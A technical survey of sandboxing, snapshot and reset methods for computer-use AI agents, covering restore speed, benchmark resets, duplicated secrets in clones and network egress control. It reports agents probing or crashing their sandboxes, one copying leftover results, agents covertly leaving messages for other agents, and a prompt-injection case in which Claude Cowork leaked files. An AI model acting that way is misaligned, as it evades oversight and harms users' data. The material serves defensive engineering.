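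With E2B, 61% of the restore time passed after the virtual machine had resumed, while the harness waited for the software inside to respond. Faster disks would do little to shorten that wait. A complete search with E2B took 1.64 to 1.86 times as long as its model calls and actions alone. With CubeSandbox it took 1.74 to 2.04 times as long, and with DeltaBox only 1 to 2% longer.

### How DeltaBox restores in two milliseconds

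Linux can copy a running process almost instantly with an operation called a fork. The copy shares each page of the original's memory until one of them changes it. Hu and colleagues explain that a host can't fork a microVM this way because each new microVM needs its own virtual processors, devices and records in KVM. DeltaBox avoids this problem by keeping one Firecracker microVM running and forking the agent's process inside it.

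When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox forks the process and freezes the copy as a template. At the same time, it seals the current layer of files and puts a new one on top. This takes 10.83 milliseconds but causes no delay, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model. DeltaBox also writes the process to disk with CRIU in the background.

To undo a step, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches back to the earlier file layers and forks the template. If it has already deleted the template to free memory, it uses the CRIU copy instead, which takes 9.29 milliseconds on average.

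DeltaBox restores less than E2B and CubeSandbox, so the comparison with them is not quite like for like. It doesn't roll back the guest's kernel or any files outside the task's folder. A hostile agent's changes to the guest's system software would therefore survive the restore. A team that suspects an attack should discard the whole microVM.

A virtual desktop would also be slower to restore. A fork copies only one thread of one process, but a browser has many threads and processes. When other threads or processes are running, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU. Dong and colleagues measured the 9.29 milliseconds on the same coding agents, so Firefox would probably take longer.

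### TClone and live desktops

TClone, Huang and colleagues' system for copying live desktops, makes each copy a sibling container with its own display, windows and clipboard.

TClone briefly freezes the original desktop and records its processes, threads and open files. The original resumes as soon as TClone has recorded its state, without waiting for a write to disk. TClone then recreates the processes in a new container. An addition to the Linux kernel lets each new process share memory with its original, copy-on-write, across the two containers. The copy also gets its own version of the files. TClone closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two desktops as the same client, and each copy has to connect again.

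On a desktop-class PC with an Intel Core i5 processor and 32 GB of memory, TClone copied desktops up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks, including calls to GPT-5.5, finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM. With 16 copies running, cloning took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for CRIU, and the copies used about 9 GB of memory instead of 14 GB.

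These are best cases, and the KVM baseline copied a virtual machine's full state for each branch. A system that saved only changed pages and loaded them on demand might close some of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one. Even so, running 16 desktops in 9 GB is impressive for an ordinary PC. Sixteen separate guests allowed 8 GiB each could use up to 128 GiB in total.

### The price of a shared kernel

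TClone gets much of its speed from having a single kernel, the host's, manage all the copies and share memory between them. Relying on the host's kernel gives it the same weakness as an ordinary container. TClone also adds code to that kernel, and the new code could contain flaws.

TClone can restrict each copy to the system calls and files that a program needed when a person used it. This reduces the danger, but tasks that change system settings or install software need separate, looser rules. For an agent that reads material from strangers, a plain TClone desktop is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine, even though it can undo mistakes quickly.

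*BunshinRL* (2026), a system for training agents, makes the same trade-off. It copies whole workspaces as containers to save memory. The paper acknowledges that microVMs isolate better but describes containers as sufficient for its web and desktop exercises, which need no administrator rights. This choice is easier to defend for practice tasks than for a desktop with a real person's files and logins.

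*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids direct use of the host's kernel by building on gVisor. Since gVisor's own kernel is an ordinary program, the researchers could add copying to it without changing the host's kernel or needing administrator rights. Copying a running chip-design program took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the program's work to a file and loading it again. This comparison is of little help in judging the system against TClone or DeltaBox. The copies also share one gVisor-based process on the host, and an agent that took over that process could probably reach all of them.

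DeltaBox's arrangement looks like the best compromise for an agent that may turn hostile. All the copies for one task share the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor still separates them from the host. As with containers grouped in one virtual machine, the copies should all belong to the same user. Another user would need a separate microVM, which would take longer to start than a fork.

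## Resetting desktops between tasks in evaluation and training

Researchers who test or train agents restore machines far more often than ordinary users do, sometimes several times a second, because every attempt at a task has to start from the same state. Otherwise, the result will depend on what happened earlier on that machine.

### Why every attempt needs the same start

State left over from earlier runs can raise or lower an agent's score. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, one agent couldn't generate the data it needed. It searched the disk, found five folders from earlier runs and copied their results.

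*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured the opposite effect. It gave coding agents work that another agent had submitted as finished but that still failed some hidden tests. Compared with a clean start on the same request and tests, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one of the two sets of tasks, and the ranking of the agents reversed. In most failed runs on that set, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Unrelated files on a desktop would probably do less harm than half-finished work on the same task.

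Bad starts also distort training. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a computer-use model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to a reward. For each task, the team compared 16 attempts from one starting state. An attempt with reward $r_i$ received the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Suppose all 16 agents fail, but one gets full credit because an earlier agent's finished spreadsheet is still in the folder. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so that attempt gets a weight of about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. Training would strongly reinforce whatever the lucky agent did, even if it only opened and closed a menu.

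False failures do similar damage. *Avalon-M1* notes that the training system can retry or drop a lost session, but when a faulty environment returns a score of zero, the system trains on it as if the agent had failed.

A reset can also come too early. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed actions in pairs of runs that shared a local test service. The first run requested a change that the service sometimes applied only after the second run had begun. Of the 200 pairs, 150 had this delay, and the late change altered the second run's score in all of them. The requested change never altered the second run's score when the researchers waited for it to finish, then restored the service and checked it. They built the delays in, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is.

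### One task from start to finish

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024 with 369 tasks, runs each task in a virtual machine to protect the host from the agent's mistakes and to make resets quick. Many later systems follow the pattern it set. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for running large numbers of desktops, divides the cycle into four stages: configure, reset, operate and evaluate. One OSWorld task, in which the agent must copy a screenshot into a document at the cursor, goes roughly as follows.

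1. Configure: a file for the task names the snapshot to use, the documents to download, the programs to open and the check to run at the end.
2. Reset: a controller outside the guest reverts the machine to that snapshot. It then opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line.
3. Operate: the agent works from screenshots until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
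4. Evaluate: the controller saves any open files that it needs, copies the result out of the guest and runs the check on the host.

Xie and colleagues share snapshots between tasks and use a setup script to make the changes each task needs. A separate snapshot for every task would have taken gigabytes. At 4 GB each, 369 snapshots would need about 1.5 TB.

A task can therefore start in the wrong state even when the snapshot is correct. In the screenshot task, the script pressed the arrow key every hundredth of a second. If Writer was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, lists this among the faults the lab repaired. The script now waits for a file to open before it continues.

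### How OSWorld has changed

Users reported about 300 problems in OSWorld's first 15 months. A team of about ten people spent two months fixing them and released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

At first, researchers ran OSWorld in VMware on their own computers. In summer 2024, XLANG Lab added QEMU guests inside Docker containers, which let one server run 8 or 16 desktops. The lab then moved OSWorld to AWS, where up to 50 desktops could run at once and a full evaluation took less than one hour instead of more than ten.

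AWS loaded a new machine's disk from storage piece by piece, so LibreOffice could take a minute to open the first time. Until XLANG Lab cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk settings, an agent could have lost points because of the slow disk.

Scores on the two versions can differ a lot. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 30.7% on the original and 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 38.1% to 31.3%, so the two models swapped places. Different harnesses may explain some of the change, but comparing scores across versions is clearly unsafe.

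The best system in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% of tasks, compared with about 72% for people. By August 2026, the top system on OSWorld-Verified had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email changes the task partway through. Qwen-CUA-Max, the larger of the Qwen team's two models, completed 21.2% of these tasks.

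### Three kinds of reset

A controller can destroy the machine and start another from a clean image, revert the existing machine to a snapshot, or clean up the running machine and reuse it.

| | New machine from a clean image | Revert to a snapshot | Clean up and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under a second to about 30 seconds to copy the disk, plus a full boot | Often under a second, up to several seconds for a large desktop | Usually the fastest |
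| What survives in the machine | Nothing from the last task | Nothing from after the snapshot | Anything the clean-up misses |
| Security | Removes malware that the last agent installed in the guest | The same, if the snapshot predates the malware | Malware can survive and interfere with the clean-up |
| Validity of scores | Good, if programs have finished loading | Good, if the snapshot is correct | Doubtful, because one attempt can affect the next |

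The table covers only the inside of the machine. All three methods leave websites and online accounts as they were.

Reverting to a snapshot suits most desktop benchmarks, because the browser and documents can already be open. The Qwen team restores one for every attempt. The main danger is a mistake in the snapshot. If an error message was still on screen when the snapshot was taken, every attempt starts with that message, and the scores may be consistent enough to hide the problem.

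*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents to use phones. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so between tasks the system normally just returns to the home screen, and files and clipboard contents can carry over. The researchers consider some of this leftover state useful practice for real devices, but they still do a full reset periodically because work finished earlier would otherwise make some tasks trivial. This approach is reasonable for training an agent but poorly suited to comparing two agents.

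Cleaning up a machine for reuse is also risky when agents have administrator rights. In *Avalon-M1*, agents probed the platform itself in 25 environments, including in 23 of 146 sessions of a hacking exercise. Some shut down the sandbox's main process or moved system libraries, which ended their own sessions. If the machine had been reused, the damage could have affected the next agent.

### 128 desktops on one server

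Starting with a fresh disk is much cheaper if the machines share data. Each desktop in OSGym has a 24 GB disk image, and one server runs 128 desktops. Full copies would take

$$128 \times 24\ \text{GB} = 3{,}072\ \text{GB},$$

or about 3.1 TB. OSGym uses copy-on-write at the level of the host's file system, so the 128 images took up only 366 GB, a reduction of

$$1 - \frac{366}{3{,}072} \approx 88\%.$$

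If 24 GB of that is the shared original, each desktop added about 2.7 GB of its own. Preparing a disk took 0.8 seconds instead of 30, so preparing 128 disks one after another would take under two minutes instead of 64.

The server still has to boot each guest, so OSGym starts a pool of 128 desktops before training begins. When a task ends, OSGym resets the desktop and returns it to the pool. Because disks can be prepared this quickly, there is little reason to give the next agent a used one.

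Qin and colleagues found that grouping desktops on large servers saves money because the desktops rarely all need the processor at once. Renting a separate small server for each of 128 desktops cost about $300 a day, while putting 64 on each server cost about $30. Large servers run out of memory before processor capacity, and memory was much cheaper than processors at the time.

| Processor cores | Memory | Desktops per server | Cost per desktop per day |
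|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 |
| 96 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 |
| 88 (an older model) | 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 |

The 23-cent figure therefore depends on old processors and 2025 prices. The setup also leaves little spare memory, because each desktop may use up to 6 GB and 128 of them could use all 768 GB. OSGym will not start another desktop when less than 10% of the server's memory, or less than 8 GB, is free.

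In a demonstration with 1,024 desktops, OSGym recorded 2,863 attempts in 121 seconds, not counting setup. The bill was $43. At 23 cents per desktop per day, running all 1,024 for 121 seconds would cost only about 33 cents, so nearly all the money was probably spent on setup, waiting or more expensive machines. A team estimating its own costs would need to include setup and waiting time too.

### Virtual machines inside containers

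The *OSGym* paper can seem inconsistent about whether its desktops run in virtual machines. It describes running them as Docker containers rather than virtual machines to save resources, but elsewhere describes 128 virtual machines inside containers.

In the full arrangement, given in the second description, each container holds a virtual machine monitor, which uses the host's KVM to run a complete Ubuntu desktop. The container makes the virtual machine easy to start, limit and delete, but the desktop inside still needs its own kernel and memory. The savings come mainly from shared disks and large servers.

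This setup has only one hypervisor, so it isn't nested virtualization unless the server is itself a rented virtual machine. If an agent took over the monitor, the container could still confine it, much as Firecracker's jail does, but only if the operator had kept the container's privileges low.

### Keeping thousands of desktops running

Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's original virtual machines became unstable when many ran at once. Desktops slowed or froze, and some lost their network addresses, which cut them off from the harness. The researchers switched to a slimmer Ubuntu image under QEMU in Docker and linked many servers into one cluster, which could run several thousand desktops.

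In OSGym, 128 virtual machines reached kernel limits on the host, such as the number of files it could watch for changes, and some failed without an error message, so Qin and colleagues raised the limits. OSGym also checks servers every ten seconds, moves a task to another desktop if the first one fails permanently, and can restart idle servers every 48 hours because their file systems slow down under heavy use.

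By default, OSGym retries a failed action up to ten times. This rescues many runs, but if the agent clicks Submit and only the confirmation gets lost, a retry might submit the form twice. A controller should check the screen before repeating an action like that.

*Qwen-CUA* describes a much larger fleet. The Qwen team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough for tens of thousands of desktops, although the training run it describes in detail used up to 2,000 at a time. Each update to the model involved up to 20 attempts at each of 128 tasks, of which the team kept 16 per task. Over 1,000 updates, that makes

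$$128 \times 20 \times 1{,}000 = 2.56\ \text{million}$$

attempts in about five days, or roughly six a second. By Little's law, if each reset took 30 seconds, about 180 desktops would be resetting at any moment. At 0.8 seconds, the number would be about five.

### Passing a machine from one agent to another

Sometimes the next agent is meant to take over a desktop as the previous agent left it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model splits a task among several agents, each with its own virtual machine. If one agent finds a set of hotels and another has to compare them, the second can take over the first one's desktop with the browser tabs still open, and the system skips the usual setup.

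To support retries, the system saves the state before each subtask and gives every new attempt its own copy, so a failed attempt can't affect the next. On one type of machine, the copies are layers on a shared disk. The system deletes the newest layers first, because removing an older one would break every copy that depends on it.

The manager can also hand over selected files instead of the whole machine. After each subtask, it chooses which files to keep from a list of those the agent added or changed. This is safer when the next agent needs only a document, because the browser's logins and any malware running in the old machine aren't passed on. The files could still contain planted instructions. Koh and colleagues also warn that the screenshots and files passing through the manager may include private documents, passwords or cookies.

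Success on OSWorld rose from 43.8% with a single agent to 48.5% with several agents managed by a stronger model. On a set of long web tasks, it rose from 8.5% to 34%. Each task needed 64 GB of memory instead of 16 GB. All the agents working on a task have to be scored as a single attempt, since each depends on what the others did.

### Websites, clocks and accounts

Resetting a desktop to the same state doesn't reset the websites it visits. XLANG Lab found tasks that had stopped working because a shopping site now required visitors to prove they were human, or because speedtest.net had removed the button for exporting results. It sent some traffic through other network addresses and replaced the most difficult sites. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 websites and services, including email, banking and team chat. This gives every agent the same pages, but a high score there doesn't show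 how well an agent copes when a real site changes its layout.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged that 23 of these marks were wrong. In seven cases the task was broken, for example because a search engine was down or an OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. In the other 16, the agent had succeeded but the checking program had rejected a valid answer. Better resets would fix only some of the seven. The review left out attempts marked as successes, so it doesn't show how often agents were wrongly marked as successful.

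Tasks tied to a date, such as booking a campsite for next July, eventually become impossible. XLANG Lab lengthened some booking periods and made more of its checks calculate dates from the day of the test. Restoring a snapshot can also set the guest's clock back to the snapshot's date. Secure websites may fail to load if the clock stays wrong, and saved logins may have expired once it jumps forward.

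Accounts keep their state unless somebody resets them separately. If one agent submits the hotel receipt to a shared expense account, the next agent may get a duplicate-claim warning, even on a new machine. The Qwen team avoids this with imitation web services that can load a chosen state for each task, keep sessions apart and reset afterwards. A team that has to use a real service could give each attempt its own test account.

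Agents can also use outside accounts to leave information for each other. During hacking tests that AISI ran in 2026, one agent posted public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Other agents found and used them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Giving each agent a fresh virtual machine would not have removed those messages.

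Published benchmarks rarely include enough detail to rule out such links. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten benchmarks. Eight had clear descriptions of how state was reset or deliberately kept, but only three had clear evidence that runs were separate. For six, including OSWorld, the documents didn't cover what happened to operations still running when the agent stopped. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping a list of everything an agent starts or creates that might outlast its run, with evidence that each item has finished or is gone.

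## What restoring a snapshot does not undo

If an agent submits a €184 hotel claim at 10:03 and the harness then restores the desktop to its 10:00 snapshot, the half-completed form comes back but the claim stays on the company's expense site. If the agent then completes and submits the restored form, it will claim for the hotel twice.

### Effects outside the machine

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo anything the guest has already sent to another computer. Sometimes the damage can be repaired in other ways: a company can refund a payment, a developer can push a change that removes bad code, and a cloud storage service may keep old versions of files. But someone may have copied the code before it was removed, and a later correction can't change the fact that a customer has read an email.

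Synchronised folders can even undo a restore inside the guest. If the agent deletes a folder that synchronises with cloud storage, the cloud copy is deleted too. Restoring the machine brings back the local copy, but once the synchronising program reconnects, it will probably delete that copy to match the cloud. The user then has to rely on the storage service's backups.

Running several copies of a desktop multiplies the problem. Huang and colleagues point out that existing desktops don't distinguish an action the agent is only trying out from one it means to keep. If 16 copies each try a different way to finish the expense report, they could submit 16 claims.

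One partial defence is to close outside connections whenever the machine is copied or restored, as TClone does. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* describes the same step for training agents. Closing the connections stops two copies from writing to the same one, but it interrupts uploads and live sessions. It also doesn't prevent the duplicate claims, because each copy can reconnect with the same login.

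Huang and colleagues therefore suggest applying a stricter policy before a copy contacts the outside world again. The harness could restrict the copy's network access, which is safe but useless for a task that depends on a live website. It could also hold back outgoing actions until it has chosen which copy to keep. That works for an email, since the agent rarely needs the reply straight away, but it works badly for a hotel booking, where the next form requires a confirmation number that the agent gets only after the booking goes through.

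Asking a person to approve each outgoing action avoids both problems but uses up the person's attention, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. It makes sense to ask only when the copy the harness has chosen is about to do something hard to reverse. TClone does not try to undo emails or payments.

### Two machines with the same secrets

Every machine restored from one snapshot starts with the same memory and disk, including values that should be unique. On the mailing list of the management tool libvirt (2016), a contributor gave as examples the machine's ID, the keys that identify it to people logging in remotely, and its network card's address. For this reason, libvirt tries to prevent people from starting several machines from one snapshot. Two clones with the same network settings can also disrupt each other on a shared network, according to *#snapsafety*, a FOSDEM talk summary.

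Clones of a desktop also share the browser's login tokens. Some websites issue a new token at each renewal and cancel the old one. If one clone renews the token and another then uses the old one, the site may treat this as theft and log out both machines.

#### How two clones make the same key

Programs get most of their random numbers by calculation. A generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and the next state. A toy version, whose output is simply its new state, might use the rule

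$$x_{n+1} = (17x_n + 43) \bmod 100.$$

Suppose the random number generator's state is 27 when the host takes the snapshot. Clone A draws 2, 77 and 52 to make a key. Clone B also starts from 27, so it makes the same key. If clone B first reseeds its generator by adding a fresh random number, say 31, the state becomes 58 and its key is 29, 36 and 55.

Real random number generators have far larger states and much better rules, but they are just as deterministic. If a million machines each choose a 128-bit key independently, the probability that any two keys match is about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$, but two clones that make the same requests without reseeding are certain to generate the same key. If the clones belong to different customers, each customer then has the other's private key.

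#### From a prediction to a working attack

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum predicted this kind of failure in *When Virtual Is Harder than Real* (2005). Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek demonstrated it in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), using ordinary web browsers and servers restored from snapshots. Repeated random numbers could expose encrypted sessions and, in one case, a server's long-term signing key.

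The signing key was for DSA, a signature method that needs a new secret random number $k$ for every signature. For a message with fingerprint $h$, the signature contains a number $r$, which depends only on $k$ and public values, and

$$s = k^{-1}(h + xr) \bmod q,$$

where $x$ is the private key and $q$ is a public prime number. If two clones sign different messages with the same $k$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

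$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2} \bmod q, \qquad x = \frac{s_1k - h_1}{r} \bmod q.$$

Everything on the right of the first equation is public, so anyone with both signatures can work out $k$ and then the private key. This is true even if the key was perfectly random when an administrator installed it years earlier.

Cloning was still fairly unusual in 2010, but cloud providers have since made it routine because it shortens start-up. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), from AWS, addresses the secrets stored in a snapshot and the values its clones share. It proposes letting programs mark sensitive memory for the kernel to wipe before the machine is suspended, and letting them use a system-wide counter to detect when they are running in a restored machine.

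#### The generation identifier

Microsoft defined a way to tell a guest that it has been restored, called the virtual machine generation identifier, or VMGenID. This is a 128-bit random number that the hypervisor places in the guest's memory. According to the UAPI Group's specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the number changes when someone clones the machine or restores it from a snapshot or backup. It stays the same through a pause, a reboot or a move to another host, because none of these duplicates the machine or returns it to an earlier state.

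Firecracker supports the identifier, and Linux mixes the new value into the kernel's random-number generator after a restore. Programs that ask the kernel for random numbers then get different ones in each clone. However, AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because it depends on the guest handling a notification, and a program could request a random number in the short gap before the kernel does so.

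Programs that run their own random number generators are a larger gap. Chalios (2022) noted in *#snapsafe* that these generators, and any IDs already created, remain identical after cloning. Firecracker's guidance offers no general fix for them. An earlier version of that guidance, *Entropy for Clones*, recommends avoiding such programs before the snapshot and deleting the file in which Linux saves random data for the next boot. It also warns that all clones report the same boot ID, a random label the kernel creates at startup.

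Newer software makes it easier for programs to handle a restore. *ptp* (Itazuri, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, describes a counter that ordinary programs can read and a notification they can wait for. A program could then replace its IDs, reconnect to servers and reseed its random number generator. Firecracker added support in version 1.15 in March 2026, but each program still has to respond. Even a program that checks the counter before using a key can use an old one if the host takes the snapshot between the check and the use.

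The simplest precaution is to create secrets only after the machine starts. AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends this for Lambda MicroVMs, which all start from a snapshot of the customer's running application. Customers can replace old IDs and secrets using a hook, which is their own code that runs when each new machine starts. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works safely with snapshots. A team could prepare an agent's desktop the same way by opening the browser before taking the snapshot and logging in afterwards.

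The identifier doesn't help with processes copied inside a running guest. DeltaBox forks the agent's process without restoring the virtual machine, so the hypervisor doesn't change the identifier. *Random generator state cloning*, part of the documentation for the Mbed TLS encryption library, warns that a forked process can inherit an active random number generator. A system that forks agents has to reseed those generators itself.

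### Old software and old intrusions

Garfinkel and Rosenblum also warned that going back to an earlier state can undo security work. Suppose a team prepares a desktop snapshot on 1 March, and the browser's developer fixes a serious flaw on 10 March. A desktop restored from it on 20 March still has the flaw. It may download the fix during the task, but the next reset removes it, so every task begins with a vulnerable browser.

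The team has to put the fix into the starting image. If it rebuilds the image every 30 days and fixes arrive at random times, the average delay is 15 days. Rebuilding daily cuts that to half a day, but each new image needs testing, because an update that moves a button could change how an agent performs. The team should add urgent browser fixes without waiting for the next scheduled rebuild.

Restoring a snapshot can also bring back old permissions if the guest itself decides who may log in. A deleted account, an old password or a former employee's access key can work again. Restoring a login token that a website has cancelled does no harm, because the website will still reject it. Permissions that matter are therefore safer on a server outside the guest.

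A snapshot preserves any intrusion that happened before it was taken. If an agent ran a malicious program at 9:50, the 10:00 snapshot contains that program, possibly already running in memory. Restoring the latest snapshot repairs an accidental deletion, but after a suspected attack it may restart the malware. An operator who doesn't know when the attack began should build a new machine from trusted installation files. The operator should also check the saved session history, since it may still contain the planted instruction that started the attack.

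### When the agent's memory and the world disagree

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) studied what happens when an agent continues from an earlier state. It examined 12 systems and tested five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress, such as its conversation and completed steps. Hermes and Cline mainly save project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine.

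The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, using DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen snapshot and looked for five kinds of failure. The agent could resume with some of its internal state missing from the snapshot, or with saved parts from different moments. The outside world could have changed since the save. The agent could also make a different choice the second time, or forget an outside action it had already taken.

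| System | Missing state | Mismatched parts | Changed outside world | Different choice | Forgotten action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

Each number is a count of runs out of 347, and one run could have several failures. E2B avoided the first two kinds of failure because it saves memory and files together, which is an advantage of whole-machine snapshots. That advantage is easy to lose if the harness runs outside the virtual machine, as it should for security. The harness's conversation and records then aren't in the snapshot, so the operator has to restore them to the same moment.

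These figures don't measure how often attackers would succeed. The researchers counted a change as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or alter its result, which covers many ordinary errors. They built attacks from 30 of the failures, and all 30 worked, but the attacks assumed that the agent had loaded malicious instructions. Forgotten outside actions occurred in only 2.3% of all runs, mainly because most tasks involved local files, databases or simulations. An agent that mostly sends emails and submits forms would have many more chances to repeat a forgotten action.

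Three detailed demonstrations show that restoring a snapshot can cause harm even when nobody has tampered with it. In Hermes, a restore brought back malicious code that the agent had removed, but the agent still had its record that the cleaned code had passed its security check. In Cline, the agent returned to a step meant for a test mailbox, but the mail service had since switched to a real one, so the agent set up forwarding on the real mailbox. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments.

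#### Preventing a second payment

Recovery can still go wrong whether an agent records a payment before or after making it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and deliberately caused a failure between the action and the record. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action it had never carried out.

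Preventing a duplicate payment after a restore requires support from the outside service. One method is to give each payment a unique reference, and the service treats a second request with the same reference as a repeat. The reference must survive the restore, so the harness could store it outside the guest or base it on the invoice number. A new random reference created after the restore would let the second payment through. An agent that clicks a Submit button usually can't supply a reference, so the harness should have it check the site's list of recent claims before trying again.

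Wu and colleagues also recommend saving exact times, versions and names instead of words such as "now" or "current state", which change meaning after a restore. They found 1,357 such references in the agents' saved states. Where an agent might choose differently the second time, they suggest saving clearer instructions about what to do next and what counts as success. A restored agent should also repeat any security check whose result it plans to rely on. The experiments measured the failures but didn't test these remedies.

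### Keeping evidence before a reset

A reset removes malware from the guest, along with the evidence of how it got there. Restoring a compromised desktop quickly therefore conflicts with keeping it untouched for an investigation. A service that automatically clears idle machines, as AgentCore does, may destroy the evidence before anyone notices a problem.

Logs therefore have to leave the machine while the agent is working. A log kept in the guest could lose its last entries in a crash, even if the agent hadn't altered it. The harness can record the actions it sends, and the host can record network connections. Both can send their records to a separate server, where the guest can't delete them. Huang and colleagues include audit logs among the requirements for running several copies of an agent safely. Each log entry should identify the copy and the snapshot it came from. Otherwise, an investigator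 may not be able to tell which of 16 near-identical desktops submitted a claim.

Logs don't capture everything, so an operator who suspects an attack should usually pause the guest, cut off its network access, and save its memory and disk before resetting it. A disk snapshot alone would miss a program that existed only in memory. The operator can give the user a new desktop in the meantime. Investigators should keep the saved machine offline, because resuming it would restart any malware and bring back any login tokens that still work.

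Saving every machine in full would be impractical for a large operation. At 8.6 GB per attempt, saving the memory from all 2.56 million attempts in a training run like the Qwen team's would take about 22 million GB. A more realistic policy is to keep logs for every session and full snapshots only for suspicious ones. Those snapshots may contain passwords and private documents, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

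## Networks, shared folders and credentials

A virtual machine with no connections would be very safe, but an agent inside it couldn't file an expense report. For that, it needs the receipts, a route to the expense site and a way to log in. The operator has to open a channel through the boundary for each of these, and even an intact hypervisor doesn't control how the agent uses them. A receipt sent to the expense site and a client list sent to a thief both leave the guest as ordinary network data, so the hypervisor can't distinguish between them.

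### Internet access

Agents use the internet to open websites, call online services and download files. Any data in the guest can leave by the same route, and malware and planted instructions can come in. Operators usually control this with default-deny egress, which means blocking all network traffic that leaves the sandbox except traffic to an allowlist of approved destinations.

The block has to be outside the guest, since an agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall inside it. It also has to cover name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address, because a guest can hide data in the names it looks up. The operator should also block access to services on the host and to printers, file servers and other machines on the local network, because these often accept requests from nearby machines without a password.

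An allowlist takes work to maintain. A single web page may load its text, fonts and payment form from a dozen addresses, and if one is missing from the list, the Submit button may not appear. Open-ended research makes the list even harder to write, because nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need. The research can be done in a separate virtual machine that has broad internet access but no private files or logins, with only the findings passed to the main agent. Anthropic describes a similar division of work between agents, and warns that the findings can still carry planted instructions, so the main agent shouldn't trust them more than any other text from the web.

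Blocking access by default can also save the user effort. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that denies network access by default and allows changes only in the project folder. Permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside those limits. That sandbox uses the operating system's restrictions, but a virtual machine with the same rules should reduce requests in a similar way.

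#### A leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork's virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that files could still leak. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a file that contains hidden instructions, and asks Claude to analyze the documents. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asks the user to approve any step.

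The upload went to Anthropic's servers, which were on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without them, but it used a key the attacker had supplied for a different account. Anthropic has confirmed the leak and says the sandbox worked perfectly. PromptArmor staged the theft with its own files, so the demonstration doesn't show that any customer lost data. The first test used Claude Haiku, and a second test with the stronger Opus 4.5 also succeeded.

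Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now calls it a "capability grant", because approving a site lets the agent use every function the site offers, including uploads to strangers' accounts. To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can refuse them. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine.

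The proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that the source of a request can be identified there, but that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A proxy on the host could also identify the source, and would be safer against a hostile agent, which might take over the virtual machine and tamper with a proxy inside it.

An agent can leak data even through messages to its own user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email the user's inbox without approval. The emails could include images from outside websites, so opening an email could send private download links to an attacker. Operators who allow email have to consider what the mail program does with a message as well as who receives it.

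### Package mirrors and the OpenAI incident

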